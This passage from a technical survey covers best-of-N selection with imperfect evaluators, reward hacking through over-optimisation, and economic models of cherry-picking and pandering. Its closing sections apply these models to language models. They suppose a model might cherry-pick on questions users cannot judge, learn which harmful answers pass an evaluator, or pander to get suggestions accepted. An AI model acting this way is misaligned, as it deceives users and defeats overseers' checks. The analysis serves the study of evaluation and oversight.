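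The evaluator rejects all *N* candidates with probability (1 − *s*)^*N*, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*. An accepted candidate is correct with probability *a*/*s*. Because the candidates are independent, this doesn't depend on how many others the evaluator accepted. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

success = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

As *N* grows, the success rate approaches *a*/*s*, the *precision ceiling*. More sampling makes the evaluator more likely to accept something, but does not change the share of accepted candidates that are correct.

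In the proof, Iyengar gives each candidate a random arrival time and takes the first acceptable one, much as Kleinberg and Kleinberg do with the generator's ranking. The formula therefore also describes a generator that searches privately and proposes its favourite among the candidates the evaluator would accept, if its preferences are unrelated to correctness.

Selection is worthwhile in the long run if the ceiling exceeds *p*, the accuracy of a single draw. Since *a*/*s* = *tp*/*s*, this requires *t* > *s*. Substituting for *s* gives *t* > *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *t* > *f* whenever *p* is less than 1. Any evaluator that accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones can therefore improve on a single draw, however weak it is. The size of the improvement is

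*a*/*s* − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*)/*s*

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) reaches an equivalent result for an evaluator that draws candidates until it accepts one, which takes 1/*s* draws on average. Statisticians call *t* − *f* Youden's index, which is zero for an evaluator that guesses at random.

### Two worked cases

The table shows the formula's results for a moderately accurate generator with a fairly good evaluator and for a very accurate generator with a poor evaluator.

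| | Moderate generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy *p* | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| True-accept rate *t* | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-accept rate *f* | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| *a* | 0.54 | 0.855 |
| *s* | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Success at *N* = 1 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Success at *N* = 2 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Success at *N* = 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Ceiling *a*/*s* | 0.82 | 0.96 |

With the moderate generator, selection cuts the error rate from 40 percent to 18 percent, and four candidates are enough for nearly all of that reduction. With the strong generator, the ceiling is only one point above the accuracy of a single draw. This is partly because few errors are left to remove, but the evaluator also limits the gain. If it accepted only 30 percent of wrong answers, the ceiling would be 0.98 and about two thirds of the remaining errors would disappear. A high *f* is a realistic concern with strong generators, because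 Stroebl and colleagues found that more capable models write wrong programs that pass tests more often.

In both cases, filtering a single candidate lowers success. With *N* = 1 the formula gives *tp*, which is below *p*, because the evaluator rejects some correct answers and has nothing to replace them with. Iyengar found this with an AI agent that fixes real software bugs from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark. The agent resolved 32.5 percent of the issues in one attempt, but only 25.1 percent after a language model filtered its patches. The best policy was no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more. An evaluator can also avoid the loss by choosing a candidate at random whenever it rejects them all. Success then equals *p* at *N* = 1 and rises with *N*, as long as *t* exceeds *f*.

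False acceptances matter most on hard questions, where wrong candidates far outnumber correct ones. If the generator is right 5 percent of the time, and the evaluator accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 1 percent of wrong ones, the ceiling is only 0.83. But if the false acceptance rate *f* is exactly zero, the ceiling is 1 even if the evaluator rejects many correct answers, because those rejections only increase the number of draws needed. A program that checks formal proofs comes close to a false acceptance rate of zero.

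Asking the evaluator several times and taking the majority verdict changes both *t* and *f*. Iyengar shows that this raises the ceiling only if it lowers the ratio *f*/*t*. One test replaced a single call with nine calls to language-model judges. With 64 candidates, this raised success by 4.8 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It made almost no difference on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, because many wrong answers fooled most of the judges.

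### Questions of unequal difficulty

The formula applies to one question at a time, so using it on average accuracy can give the wrong ceiling. Suppose a generator always solves the same 60 percent of questions and never solves the rest. Its average accuracy is 0.60, as in the first worked case, but its ceiling is 0.60 instead of 0.82, because selection can't help when the candidates are all right or all wrong.

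Real models lie between these extremes. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, gets a MATH problem right in 27 percent of attempts on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96 percent of the time. The actual figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems. With thousands of attempts, at least one answer is correct for 98 percent of problems, but the most common answer is correct for only about 43 percent.

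The formula also assumes that candidates for the same question are independent. Iyengar warns that if a model produces many near-copies of one wrong answer, the formula may be inaccurate, especially when *N* is large.

### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-*N* picks the candidate with the highest score instead of a random accepted one, which changes the limit. With many candidates, the winner almost always comes from the very top of the score range. Iyengar proves that the success rate then approaches the share of top-scoring answers that are correct, which may be higher or lower than *a*/*s*.

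To see how this can go wrong, suppose an evaluator gives only three different scores, and a few wrong answers have some feature that it overrates:

| Score | Correct candidates | Wrong candidates | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 28% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 49% | 10% | 83% |
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 33% |

The generator is again right 60 percent of the time. The evaluator can pick the candidate with the highest score, breaking ties at random, or it can pick at random among all candidates that score at least 0.8.

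| *N* | Success with the highest score | Success with a random accepted candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Limit | 0.33 | 0.81 |

When the highest-scoring candidate is selected, the success rate peaks at four candidates and eventually falls well below that of a single draw. The selected candidate's average score keeps rising, from 0.50 with one candidate to 0.81 with four and 0.97 with 64. This is *over-optimisation*, or reward hacking, in which true quality falls while the evaluator's score rises. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the item most.

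Taking the highest-scoring candidate can also work very well, but its reliability can vary between sets of questions. Iyengar tested Weaver, a score that combines many weak evaluators. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring candidate was correct 86 to 93 percent of the time, against about 81 percent for candidates that language-model judges had accepted. On GPQA, it was correct only about 43 percent of the time, worse than using a single judge.

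Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, explain the difference using the evaluator's ROC curve, which plots the true-accept rate *t* against the false-accept rate *f* as the acceptance threshold changes. They prove that the shape of this curve determines accuracy on each question. A threshold's ceiling depends on the ratio *t*/*f* at one point on the curve, while the limit of best-of-*N* depends on the curve's slope at its strictest end. They also find that, with the same amount of computation, redrawing until a candidate passes a threshold gives better results than best-of-*N*.

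Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, as *N* grows, true quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose only answers that score between the 50th and 90th percentiles, or above the 99.9th, are correct. The success rate is then 0.40 for one candidate, 0.61 for three, 0.05 for 50 and 0.99 for 5,000, so the curve turns twice. The theorem does hold for best-of-*N* if average quality, plotted against the score, turns at most once. This seems plausible for many evaluators, but users would have to check it on their own data.

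### Why errors limit every selection method

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* extends the argument to answers that vary in quality. It compares a selection method with a reference distribution π\* that gives good answers more often than the generator does. The *regret* is the difference in expected true value between the selection method and π\*.

The bounds depend on two quantities. If π(*y*) is the probability that the generator gives answer *y*, the *coverage coefficient* is

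*C* = E[π\*(*y*)/π(*y*)], where *y* comes from π\*

A large *C* means the generator rarely produces the kind of answer π\* gives. If π\* is the generator restricted to correct answers, *C* equals 1/*p*. The other quantity, ε², is the mean squared difference between the evaluator's score and the true value over the generator's ordinary output.

For any selection method, however many candidates it draws, and any *C* of at least 16, there is a problem on which the method's regret is at least

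¼ √(*C*ε²)

Such problems exist because ε² is an average over ordinary answers, and all of the error may fall on the rare good ones. If *C* is 100 and ε is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average squared error is 0.01. But if all of it falls on one answer in a hundred, the squared error there is 1, so the evaluator may be completely wrong about the answers that matter. With these values, the bound implies that each method has a worst-case regret of at least 0.25.

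Best-of-*N* can do worse than this bound. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

*C*/*N* + √(*N*ε²)

The term *C*/*N* reflects the risk that no candidate is good, and it shrinks as *N* grows. The term √(*N*ε²) reflects over-optimisation. Best-of-*N* can make a rare answer up to *N* times as likely as under the generator, so an error that hardly mattered on average can matter up to *N* times as much. The paper constructs problems on which regret grows in this way.

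Since *N* controls both terms, choosing it involves a trade-off. With the best choice of *N*, regret is proportional to (*C*ε²)^(1/3), whereas the lower bound is proportional to (*C*ε²)^(1/2). If *C*ε² is 0.001, these expressions equal 0.1 and about 0.03. Making the evaluator's error ε eight times smaller reduces the lower bound by a factor of eight, but best-of-*N*'s guarantee only by a factor of four.

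Best-of-*N* nearly matches the lower bound if the factor by which π\* raises any single answer's probability has a modest limit. Right-or-wrong questions meet this condition, because π\* can make every correct answer 1/*p* times as likely without raising any answer's probability by a larger factor.

### Selecting pessimistically

The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how strongly selection can favour any one answer. A parameter β sets the degree of caution:

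1. Draw *N* candidates and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the average excess over λ equals β. A candidate that scores below λ counts as zero.
3. Draw new candidates one at a time, and accept each with a probability proportional to its excess over λ.
4. Use the first accepted candidate, or an extra random draw if there is none after *N* attempts.

The method multiplies any answer's probability by at most (*R* − λ)/β, where *R* is the highest possible score. This limit does not grow with *N*.

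In the example with three scores, a β of 0.2 puts the cut-off at about 0.49. With a large *N*, the method uses an answer with a score of 0.8 in 92 percent of cases and one with a score of 1 in the other 8 percent. It is right 79 percent of the time, while the accuracy of best-of-*N* falls towards 33 percent. But β has to be large enough. With a β of 0.01, the method would use an answer with a score of 1 in 62 percent of cases and be right only 52 percent of the time.

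If β equals ε/√*C*, the method matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Users will rarely know ε or *C*, so they have to tune β on examples. The guarantee also requires somewhat more candidates than best-of-*N*, with the number growing roughly as 1/ε instead of 1/ε^(2/3). The paper tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the OASST reward model. As *N* grew, best-of-*N* first improved accuracy and then reduced it, while the pessimistic method did not lose accuracy.

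*Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that how cautiously an evaluator should treat high scores depends on how often extremely high scores occur. If they are rare, the evaluator can safely favour the highest-scoring answer, and too much caution makes it miss outstanding answers. If they are common, it should be more conservative.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that a suitable form of pessimism beats best-of-*N* in a model where the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution. In the same model, the benefits of search grow slowly. Even with a perfect evaluator, raising *N* from 100 to 10,000 improves the best candidate only from about 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations above the average. With an imperfect evaluator, raising *N* therefore risks more over-optimisation for a fairly small gain.

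### Judging by win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute the conclusion that best-of-*N* is inferior. They point out that in the earlier paper's experiments, well-tuned best-of-*N* mostly gave better results than the pessimistic method, or similar results with fewer candidates. They argue that the theory disagrees with these results because it measured the wrong thing.

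They judge a method by its *win rate*, the probability that its answer is better than a fresh answer from the generator, counting ties as half. For open-ended tasks such as conversation or creative writing, people usually compare pairs of answers, and developers train most reward models on such comparisons. Nobody observes a numerical true value in these cases. Doubling every score also changes the squared error, but best-of-*N* still selects the same answer.

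Sriraman and Block therefore measure the evaluator's error by how often it disagrees with the truth about which of two ordinary answers is better. Call this ε_pw. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that best-of-*N* falls short of π\*'s win rate by at most

*N*ε_pw + *E*_*N*(π\*, π)

*E*_*N* is the share of π\*'s probability that selection cannot reproduce even if it makes each answer up to *N* times as likely. For right-or-wrong questions, it is zero once *N* reaches 1/*p*. The paper also proves that, apart from a logarithmic factor, no other selection method has a better worst case than best-of-*N* with a well-chosen *N*.

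The two papers are compatible because they value rare, exceptional answers differently. Suppose 999 answers in 1,000 have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the last is worth 1,000. A method that always returns the best ordinary answer wins 99.9 percent of comparisons, and one that always returns the exceptional answer wins 99.95 percent. Their win rates are almost equal, but their expected values are about 1 and 1,000.

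Expected value is the better measure if a single outstanding result can make up for many ordinary ones, as in a search for research ideas or new drugs. Win rate seems better for a chatbot whose users mainly want a good reply each time. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures rank methods the same way.

The choice of measure also affects how to read the guarantees of delegated search. In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's worst case, an evaluator that accepts ordinary candidates loses half of the expected value because it misses the rare, very valuable one, but it would lose very little by win rate.

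A good win rate still depends on choosing the right *N*, because the term *N*ε_pw grows with every extra candidate. To remedy this, Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random among the top 1/*M* of candidates by score. The evaluator can then increase *N* freely while *M* stays fixed. In the three-score example, choosing from the top half is right about 80 percent of the time when *N* is large. They also prove that the earlier pessimistic method can have a far worse win rate than this rule.

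### Choosing the number of candidates

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) studies how many candidates to use in ordinary best-of-*N*, using a model in which every answer is a number. The generator's answers vary around some average, and the judge scores answers higher the closer they are to its own estimate of the truth. If that estimate is exactly right, the squared error of the chosen answer eventually falls in proportion to 1/*N*², so doubling the number of candidates cuts it to a quarter. If the estimate is far enough off, the error is lowest at a finite *N*.

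For example, suppose the truth is 0, the generator's answers are normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's estimate of the truth is −2. With one candidate, the mean squared error is 2. Choosing the candidate closest to −2 counteracts the generator's upward bias, and with five candidates the error falls to 0.47. Beyond five, selection overcorrects, and the error rises to 0.63 with ten and approaches 4 as the number of candidates grows.

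Halder and Pehlevan found a similar best *N* when Mistral-7B-Instruct judged answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. With a much better judge, which checked each step of the reasoning, errors kept falling almost steadily as *N* grew. They also found that choosing an answer at random, with a preference for high scores, can work better than always choosing the highest-scoring one. The models are small and older, and Halder and Pehlevan describe the match with their theory as qualitative.

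The scores alone don't show which *N* is best. Schweisthal and colleagues drew 512 answers to each of 1,319 GSM8K problems from three models and scored them with a version of the OASST reward model. The selected answer's average score rose with *N*, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. A company that watched only the score would have kept adding candidates after accuracy had started to fall.

Finding the peak requires some information about true quality. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm needs both a score and a true value for every sampled candidate. Schweisthal and colleagues' method needs only one answer of known quality per prompt, plus a set of ungraded answers, because best-of-*N* changes an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its rank. If a share *F* of the generator's answers score lower than a given answer, best-of-*N* makes that answer *N* × *F*^(*N*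 − 1) times as likely. With eight candidates, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.8 times as likely, and one at the median only a sixteenth as likely. Weighting the known results by this factor gives an estimate of accuracy for each *N*, which the method then improves with predictions from a reward model.

The estimates become less precise as *N* grows, because a large search would select few of the graded answers. In a simulation, the 95 percent confidence interval was about 0.05 wide for eight candidates and 0.46 wide for 256. Choosing the *N* with the best estimate can therefore be a mistake. Schweisthal and colleagues offer a safer rule, which uses more than one candidate only if the lower end of a confidence interval shows an improvement over a single draw. With enough data, the rule avoids harm with at least the probability that the user set in advance. In a test with Qwen3.5-4B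 and the OASST reward model, always using 256 candidates often reduced accuracy, and the safer rule led to fewer harmful choices than choosing the *N* with the best estimate.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) distinguishes whether over-optimisation will eventually happen from whether it will happen within a realistic budget. It uses labelled examples to check how well the highest scores match actual results, then uses separate data to set the budget. If errors appear in only one answer in a million, they are unlikely to affect someone who draws 16.

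Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, also chooses which model to sample from and how much checking to do. It estimates the terms of the success formula from a small set of labelled questions. On new questions, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available plan, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of it in some setting. SPLIT was less accurate at predicting the results of picking the highest-scoring answer, because those results depend on the few answers with the top scores, and a small sample contains hardly any of them.

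## The view that more choice for the generator undermines trust

Ali and colleagues consider a generator with its own interests and an evaluator that often can't judge the generator's proposals. They find that giving the generator more options can lead the evaluator to reject most proposals, even though most would benefit the evaluator.

### Proposals the evaluator may be unable to judge

As in the basic model of delegated search, the generator proposes one of its candidates, and both sides get zero if the evaluator rejects it. Every candidate would benefit the generator, but some would harm the evaluator. With probability λ, the evaluator learns exactly what the proposal is worth to each side. Otherwise it learns only that there is a proposal. The generator doesn't know which will happen, and the evaluator has not committed to an acceptance rule.

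The model also assumes that the average candidate benefits the evaluator, so the evaluator would accept a candidate picked at random. Any mistrust must therefore come from how the generator chooses. One of the paper's examples is the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. Critics suspected that one article, which committed member countries to defend each other, was a ploy to move power from Congress to the president.

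In the paper's main example, a candidate is worth *y* to the generator and 2 − *y* to the evaluator. The values of *y* follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so most are small and a few are large. The average candidate is worth 1 to each side, and about 86 percent of candidates benefit both.

Suppose the evaluator can never judge a proposal (λ = 0). The generator then has no reason to hold back and proposes the candidate with the highest *y*. With *n* candidates, the highest *y* averages

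1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

The evaluator gains from accepting only if this sum is below 2. With three candidates the sum is 1.83, so the evaluator gains 0.17 on average. With four it is 2.08, so the evaluator does better to reject everything.

If the evaluator can always judge (λ = 1), it accepts any proposal that benefits it, and the generator proposes the highest *y* below 2. More candidates now make agreement more likely, but the generator takes most of the gain. The evaluator's average payoff falls from 1.14 with one candidate to 0.53 with eight.

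### Why the evaluator has to randomise

In an intermediate case, with eight candidates and λ = 1/4, the generator has two proposals worth considering. It can *cherry-pick* by proposing its favourite candidate even though this harms the evaluator, or *moderate* by proposing its favourite among the candidates that benefit both.

An evaluator that can judge accepts only the moderate proposal. One that can't judge has to treat both alike, and accepts with some probability *q*. A moderate proposal therefore passes with probability λ + (1 − λ)*q*, and a cherry-picked one with probability (1 − λ)*q*. The generator cherry-picks only if

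*y* of the favourite / *y* of the moderate proposal > 1 + λ/((1 − λ)*q*)

If the evaluator always accepted proposals it couldn't judge, *q* would be 1 and the right-hand side would be 4/3. The generator would then cherry-pick whenever it valued its favourite at least a third more than the moderate proposal. This would happen so often that the evaluator would lose about 0.7 on average each time it accepted a proposal it couldn't judge, so it would do better to reject.

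But always rejecting isn't stable either. If *q* were zero, a harmful proposal could never pass, so the generator would always moderate. Blind acceptance would then be worth 0.53 on average, so the evaluator would do better to accept.

In equilibrium the evaluator therefore accepts only some of the proposals it can't judge, at the rate that makes accepting them worth zero on average. In this example *q* is about 0.17. The generator then cherry-picks only if its favourite is worth nearly three times as much to it as the moderate proposal. The generator doesn't need to randomise, because for almost any set of candidates one of its two options is strictly better.

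As a result, 84 percent of proposals benefit both sides, but only 34 percent pass. The evaluator accepts the good proposals among those it can judge (0.25 × 0.84 = 0.21) and 17 percent of the proposals it can't judge (0.75 × 0.17 = 0.13). This is rational, because it gains only about 0.5 on average from a good proposal but loses about 2.5 from a harmful one.

### What mistrust costs and what commitment recovers

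The table shows average payoffs in the same example under five arrangements. The two rows in which the evaluator commits were calculated from the model's assumptions, and the other three come from the paper.

| Arrangement | Generator | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody commits | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| The generator commits to proposing only mutual gains | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Chance decides which candidate to propose | 0.90 | 1.03 |
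| The evaluator commits to rejecting whatever it can't judge | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| The evaluator also commits to rejecting anything worth less than 1.5 to it | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Being able to choose hurts the generator here. It would get about 55 percent more if it gave up the choice and proposed a random candidate, because the evaluator would then accept every proposal it couldn't judge. The evaluator would gain even more, since a random candidate is usually better for it than the moderated one the generator would otherwise propose.

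Even a crude commitment to reject whatever it can't judge helps the evaluator, because the generator then has no reason to cherry-pick. The last row adds a threshold of the kind Kleinberg and Kleinberg recommend. If the evaluator could judge everything, this threshold would give it 1.62 out of a possible 1.88. Since it can judge only a quarter of proposals, it gets a quarter of 1.62. If the evaluator's ability to judge doesn't depend on the proposal, a suitable threshold should guarantee it λ/2 of the full-information benchmark, compared with 1/2 when it can judge everything.

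The best commitment may also include some blind acceptance. Ali and colleagues work out the case in which every possible option is available. The evaluator commits to how often it will accept blindly and names a target, which is the only proposal it will accept when it can judge. If the generator likes the target better, it has less reason to cherry-pick, so the evaluator can accept blindly more often. For example, suppose λ is 1/4 and the generator's favourite option, which harms the evaluator, is worth 6 to the generator. The evaluator can accept a target worth 2 to itself and 1 to the generator at most 30 percent of the time before the generator prefers to propose its favourite. It can accept a target worth 1.8 to itself and 3 to the generator up to half the time. The evaluator expects 0.6 from the first target and 0.9 from the second, so it should choose the second even though each acceptance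 is worth slightly less.

If the generator is the one that commits, its best promise may allow some harmful proposals, provided they are few enough that blind acceptance is still worthwhile. Such a promise is valuable only when λ is low enough that the evaluator would otherwise distrust the generator.

Both sides also gain if the evaluator becomes better at judging, up to a critical value of λ that is about two thirds in this example. Below that value, both payoffs rise in proportion to λ, so doubling λ from 1/4 to 1/2 doubles the generator's payoff to 1.16 and the evaluator's to 0.20. The proposals don't improve, and 84 percent of them still benefit both sides. The gain comes entirely from the acceptance rate, which rises from 34 to 68 percent. Beyond the critical value, the evaluator accepts everything it can't judge, and further scrutiny reduces the generator's payoff.

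If finding candidates takes effort, the generator also works hardest at this critical value. Aghion and Tirole had viewed scrutiny less favourably, because in their model a better-informed principal overrules the agent more often, which discourages the agent from gathering information.

### What happens as options multiply

Ali and colleagues prove that as the number of candidates grows, nearly all proposals benefit both sides, but the evaluator's payoff falls to zero. They further assume that the generator's favourite options harm the evaluator by at least some fixed amount, and that its favourites among the mutually beneficial options leave the evaluator with almost nothing.

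When the generator has many candidates, it can nearly always find a moderate proposal that is barely acceptable to the evaluator. The evaluator then gains very little from accepting a good proposal but still loses substantially from accepting a harmful one. Blind acceptance is therefore worthwhile only if cherry-picking is extremely rare. To keep it rare, the evaluator must continue to reject many of the proposals it can't judge.

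The eventual rate of blind acceptance depends on how tempting the generator's favourite is. Let *Y* be the most the generator can get from any option and *Y*⁺ the most it can get from one that benefits both. In the limit, the evaluator accepts blindly with probability at most

(λ/(1 − λ)) × *Y*⁺/(*Y* − *Y*⁺)

If *Y* is 6, *Y*⁺ is 2 and λ is 1/4, this comes to 1/6. Overall, at most 37.5 percent of proposals pass, and the generator gets at most 0.75 on average, whereas it would get close to 2 if it could commit to mutual gains. In the exponential example, *Y* has no upper limit, so blind acceptance falls to zero and the overall rate approaches λ, or 25 percent.

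### Why a faster searcher can do worse

In another version of the model, candidates arrive one at a time, and the generator decides when to stop and which one to propose. Ali and colleagues show that a generator that finds candidates faster can leave both sides worse off, even though delay harms both. They call this the *productivity paradox*.

In the exponential example, if the generator proposes the first candidate with a *y* of at least *c*, the average *y* of its proposals is *c* + 1. Accepting blindly then gives the evaluator 2 − (*c* + 1) = 1 − *c*, which is positive only if *c* is below 1. A slow generator loses too much by waiting for a high *y*, so it sets *c* low and the evaluator accepts all proposals it can't judge. A faster generator loses less by waiting and would raise *c* above 1 if the evaluator kept accepting all of these, so the evaluator has to start rejecting some.

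With λ at 1/4 and a discount rate of 1, a generator that finds an average of three candidates per unit of time proposes the first one whose *y* is at least 0.91. The generator's payoff is 0.907 and the evaluator's is 0.097. If the generator finds six per unit of time, it waits for a *y* of at least 1, and the evaluator accepts only about a third of the proposals it can't judge. The generator's payoff falls to 0.504 and the evaluator's to 0.063. Both sides could gain from a deadline that might arrive at any moment, because it would make waiting less attractive.

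### When more choice helps

In Armstrong and Vickers's model, the evaluator can verify proposals and commit to a rule. Under these conditions, giving the generator more choice benefits the evaluator, provided the evaluator rejects some proposals that would have been good for it.

Suppose the evaluator starts by accepting every proposal worth at least zero to it, then slightly raises the threshold for proposals that the generator values highly. The proposals it now rejects were worth almost nothing to it. But the generator will sometimes have another acceptable candidate to propose instead, and that one is probably worth considerably more to the evaluator. The gain outweighs the loss, so the threshold should rise with *y*, as Kleinberg and Kleinberg's θ(*y*) does.

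Armstrong and Vickers solve a case in which *x*, the value to the evaluator, is uniform between −1 and 1, and *y* is independent of it and uniform between 0 and 1. The number of candidates is random, with a Poisson distribution and a mean of μ. The best rule is to accept a proposal if

*x* ≥ μ*y*/(4 + μ*y*)

With four candidates on average, the evaluator should accept a candidate from which the generator gains nothing (*y* = 0) if it is worth at least zero. The minimum should rise to 1/3 when *y* is 0.5 and to 1/2 when *y* is 1.

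The next table gives the evaluator's expected payoff in this case under the best rule and two simpler ones.

| Average number of candidates | Accept anything worth at least 0 | Best single threshold | Best rule | Full-information benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

An evaluator that accepts every good proposal gains almost nothing from a larger search, because the generator uses the extra choice to serve its own objective. With the best acceptance rule, the evaluator gets nearly all of the available value, and a single threshold does almost as well.

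The evaluator should be more lenient if the proposals the generator prefers also tend to be good for the evaluator. If the generator must use its own resources to search, the evaluator may even do better by accepting some proposals that harm it, so that the generator still has a reason to search.

Armstrong and Vickers therefore agree with Ali and colleagues that a generator will use extra choice for its own ends. They reach different conclusions about trust because they assume different things about whether the evaluator can judge proposals and commit to a rule.

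### Pandering when both sides agree on the ranking

A generator can distort its proposals even if it ranks them as the evaluator does. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies a case in which the two sides disagree only about the fallback. For example, a university department and its dean may agree on which applicant is best, but the dean may prefer to hire nobody and save the money. The evaluator cannot check any recommendation, so it must infer what each one implies.

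The paper's example has two projects, each worth the same to the evaluator as to the generator. Project A is worth 1 or 7 and project B is worth 4 or 6, with all four combinations equally likely. Suppose the fallback is worth 5.2 to the evaluator and nothing to the generator.

If the generator always recommended the better project, a recommendation of A would mean A was worth 7. A recommendation of B would mean B was worth 4 or 6, which averages 5, so the evaluator would choose its fallback instead. The generator would then get nothing by recommending B, so it would recommend A even when A was worth only 1, and honest recommendations could not be sustained.

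The most informative equilibrium is as follows:

| Value of A | Value of B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | A |
| 7 | 6 | A |
| 1 | 6 | B |
| 1 | 4 | A a third of the time, otherwise B |

The evaluator always accepts A but accepts B a quarter of the time. The generator sometimes *panders* by recommending A because the evaluator is more likely to accept it, even though B would be better for both.

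Pandering also makes recommendations of B more credible. The generator recommends B less often when it is worth only 4, which raises the average value of a recommended B to exactly 5.2, so the evaluator is willing to accept it some of the time. With an acceptance rate of one quarter, recommending a B worth 4 gives the generator 1 on average, the same as it would get for certain from an A worth 1, so it is willing to recommend either.

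The evaluator gets 5.75 on average. It would get 6 if it let the generator decide. It would also get 6 if its fallback were worth only 5, because it could then trust every recommendation. A better fallback can therefore leave the evaluator worse off. If the fallback is worth more than 5.5, no recommendation is credible and the evaluator always uses the fallback.

Commitment also helps here. If the evaluator commits to always accepting A and accepting B a quarter of the time, the generator has no reason to recommend A when B is better. With honest recommendations, the evaluator would get about 6.1. When project values vary continuously, even the best commitment reduces pandering but doesn't eliminate it.

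The generator panders towards A although A is worth less on average, 4 compared with 5. The direction of the pandering depends on how good each project looks once the generator has said that it is the better of the two. In *Pandering to Persuade*, slides for a talk on the same work, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2011) compare job candidates from two universities. Stanford candidates are worth between 2 and 3, and Ohio State candidates between 1 and 3. An Ohio State candidate who beats a Stanford one is worth 2.66 on average, while a Stanford candidate who beats an Ohio State one is worth 2.55, so the department panders towards Ohio State.

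In other cases the favoured project is also the better one on average. Suppose the values of A and B are exponentially distributed with means of 3 and 2, and the fallback is worth 3.5. The formulas in Che and colleagues imply that the generator recommends B only if it is more than twice as good as A, and that the evaluator accepts B half the time. In 15 percent of cases, the generator recommends A even though B is better.

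More choice increases trust in this example. If only one project existed, the evaluator would reject it, because both projects' averages are below 3.5. With two projects, a recommendation shows that one is better than the other, which can raise the evaluator's estimate of it enough to accept it. Che and colleagues prove, under fairly general conditions, that the generator never gains from hiding a project. In the cherry-picking model, more choice undermines trust because the two sides disagree about the candidates themselves.

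### Applying the models to language models

These results suggest that a longer private search could make a language model's answers less trustworthy if the model has preferences that conflict with the user's and anticipates how the user will react. In that case, a user who can't judge the answers might do better with one ordinary sample than with the model's own choice among many. Both claims are inferences from economic theory, and whether language models choose outputs this way is an empirical question.

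The cherry-picking model also assumes that the evaluator either knows exactly what a proposal is worth or knows nothing about it. But a reward model or a human reviewer usually has some information about every answer, even if that information is unreliable.

A rough extension of the eight-candidate example suggests how much this matters. Suppose the evaluator gets a verdict on every proposal, which is favourable with probability *t* if the proposal is beneficial and *f* if it is harmful. If the evaluator follows these verdicts, the generator cherry-picks only when it values its favourite proposal more than *t*/*f* times as much as the moderate one.

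With *t* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.3, this ratio is 3, close to the ratio in the original equilibrium. About 84 percent of proposals would again benefit both sides, but the evaluator could follow every verdict without randomising, and about 80 percent of proposals would pass instead of 34 percent. If *f* rises to 0.7, the ratio falls to 1.3. The generator would then cherry-pick so often that even proposals with favourable verdicts would harm the evaluator on average, and the evaluator would mistrust the generator again. An imperfect evaluator can therefore avoid the trap if it catches enough harmful proposals.

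This extension assumes that *t* and *f* stay the same whatever the generator proposes. A capable generator might raise *f* by learning which harmful answers get favourable verdicts. It might also recognise which questions the user can't judge and cherry-pick on those, where λ would effectively be zero, while moderating on the rest.

The evaluator in the model also knows how the generator chooses and is exactly as suspicious as it should be. A more trusting user would be harmed by accepting bad answers rather than by rejecting good ones. In the eight-candidate example with λ at 1/4, an evaluator that accepted everything it couldn't judge would lose about 0.5 per proposal on average, while a properly suspicious one would gain 0.10.

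Pandering requires less conflict of interest, so it may be the more realistic concern for a model that developers have trained to get its suggestions accepted. Suppose a programmer asks such a model how to fix a bug and can always leave the code as it is. The model may recommend a familiar fix over a better but unusual one, because the programmer is more likely to reject the unusual one. Asking the model to justify its choice would help only if the programmer could check some of the justification.

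## What the evaluator must be able to check and know in advance

Kleinberg and Kleinberg's threshold guarantees half of the benchmark only if the evaluator measures each proposal's value without error and knows both *n* and the distribution of values. Later papers drop these assumptions one at a time, and the evaluator then usually can't guarantee any fixed share of the full-information benchmark. At best, it can guarantee a share of what an ideal evaluator with the same limitation could achieve.

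### When checking costs money

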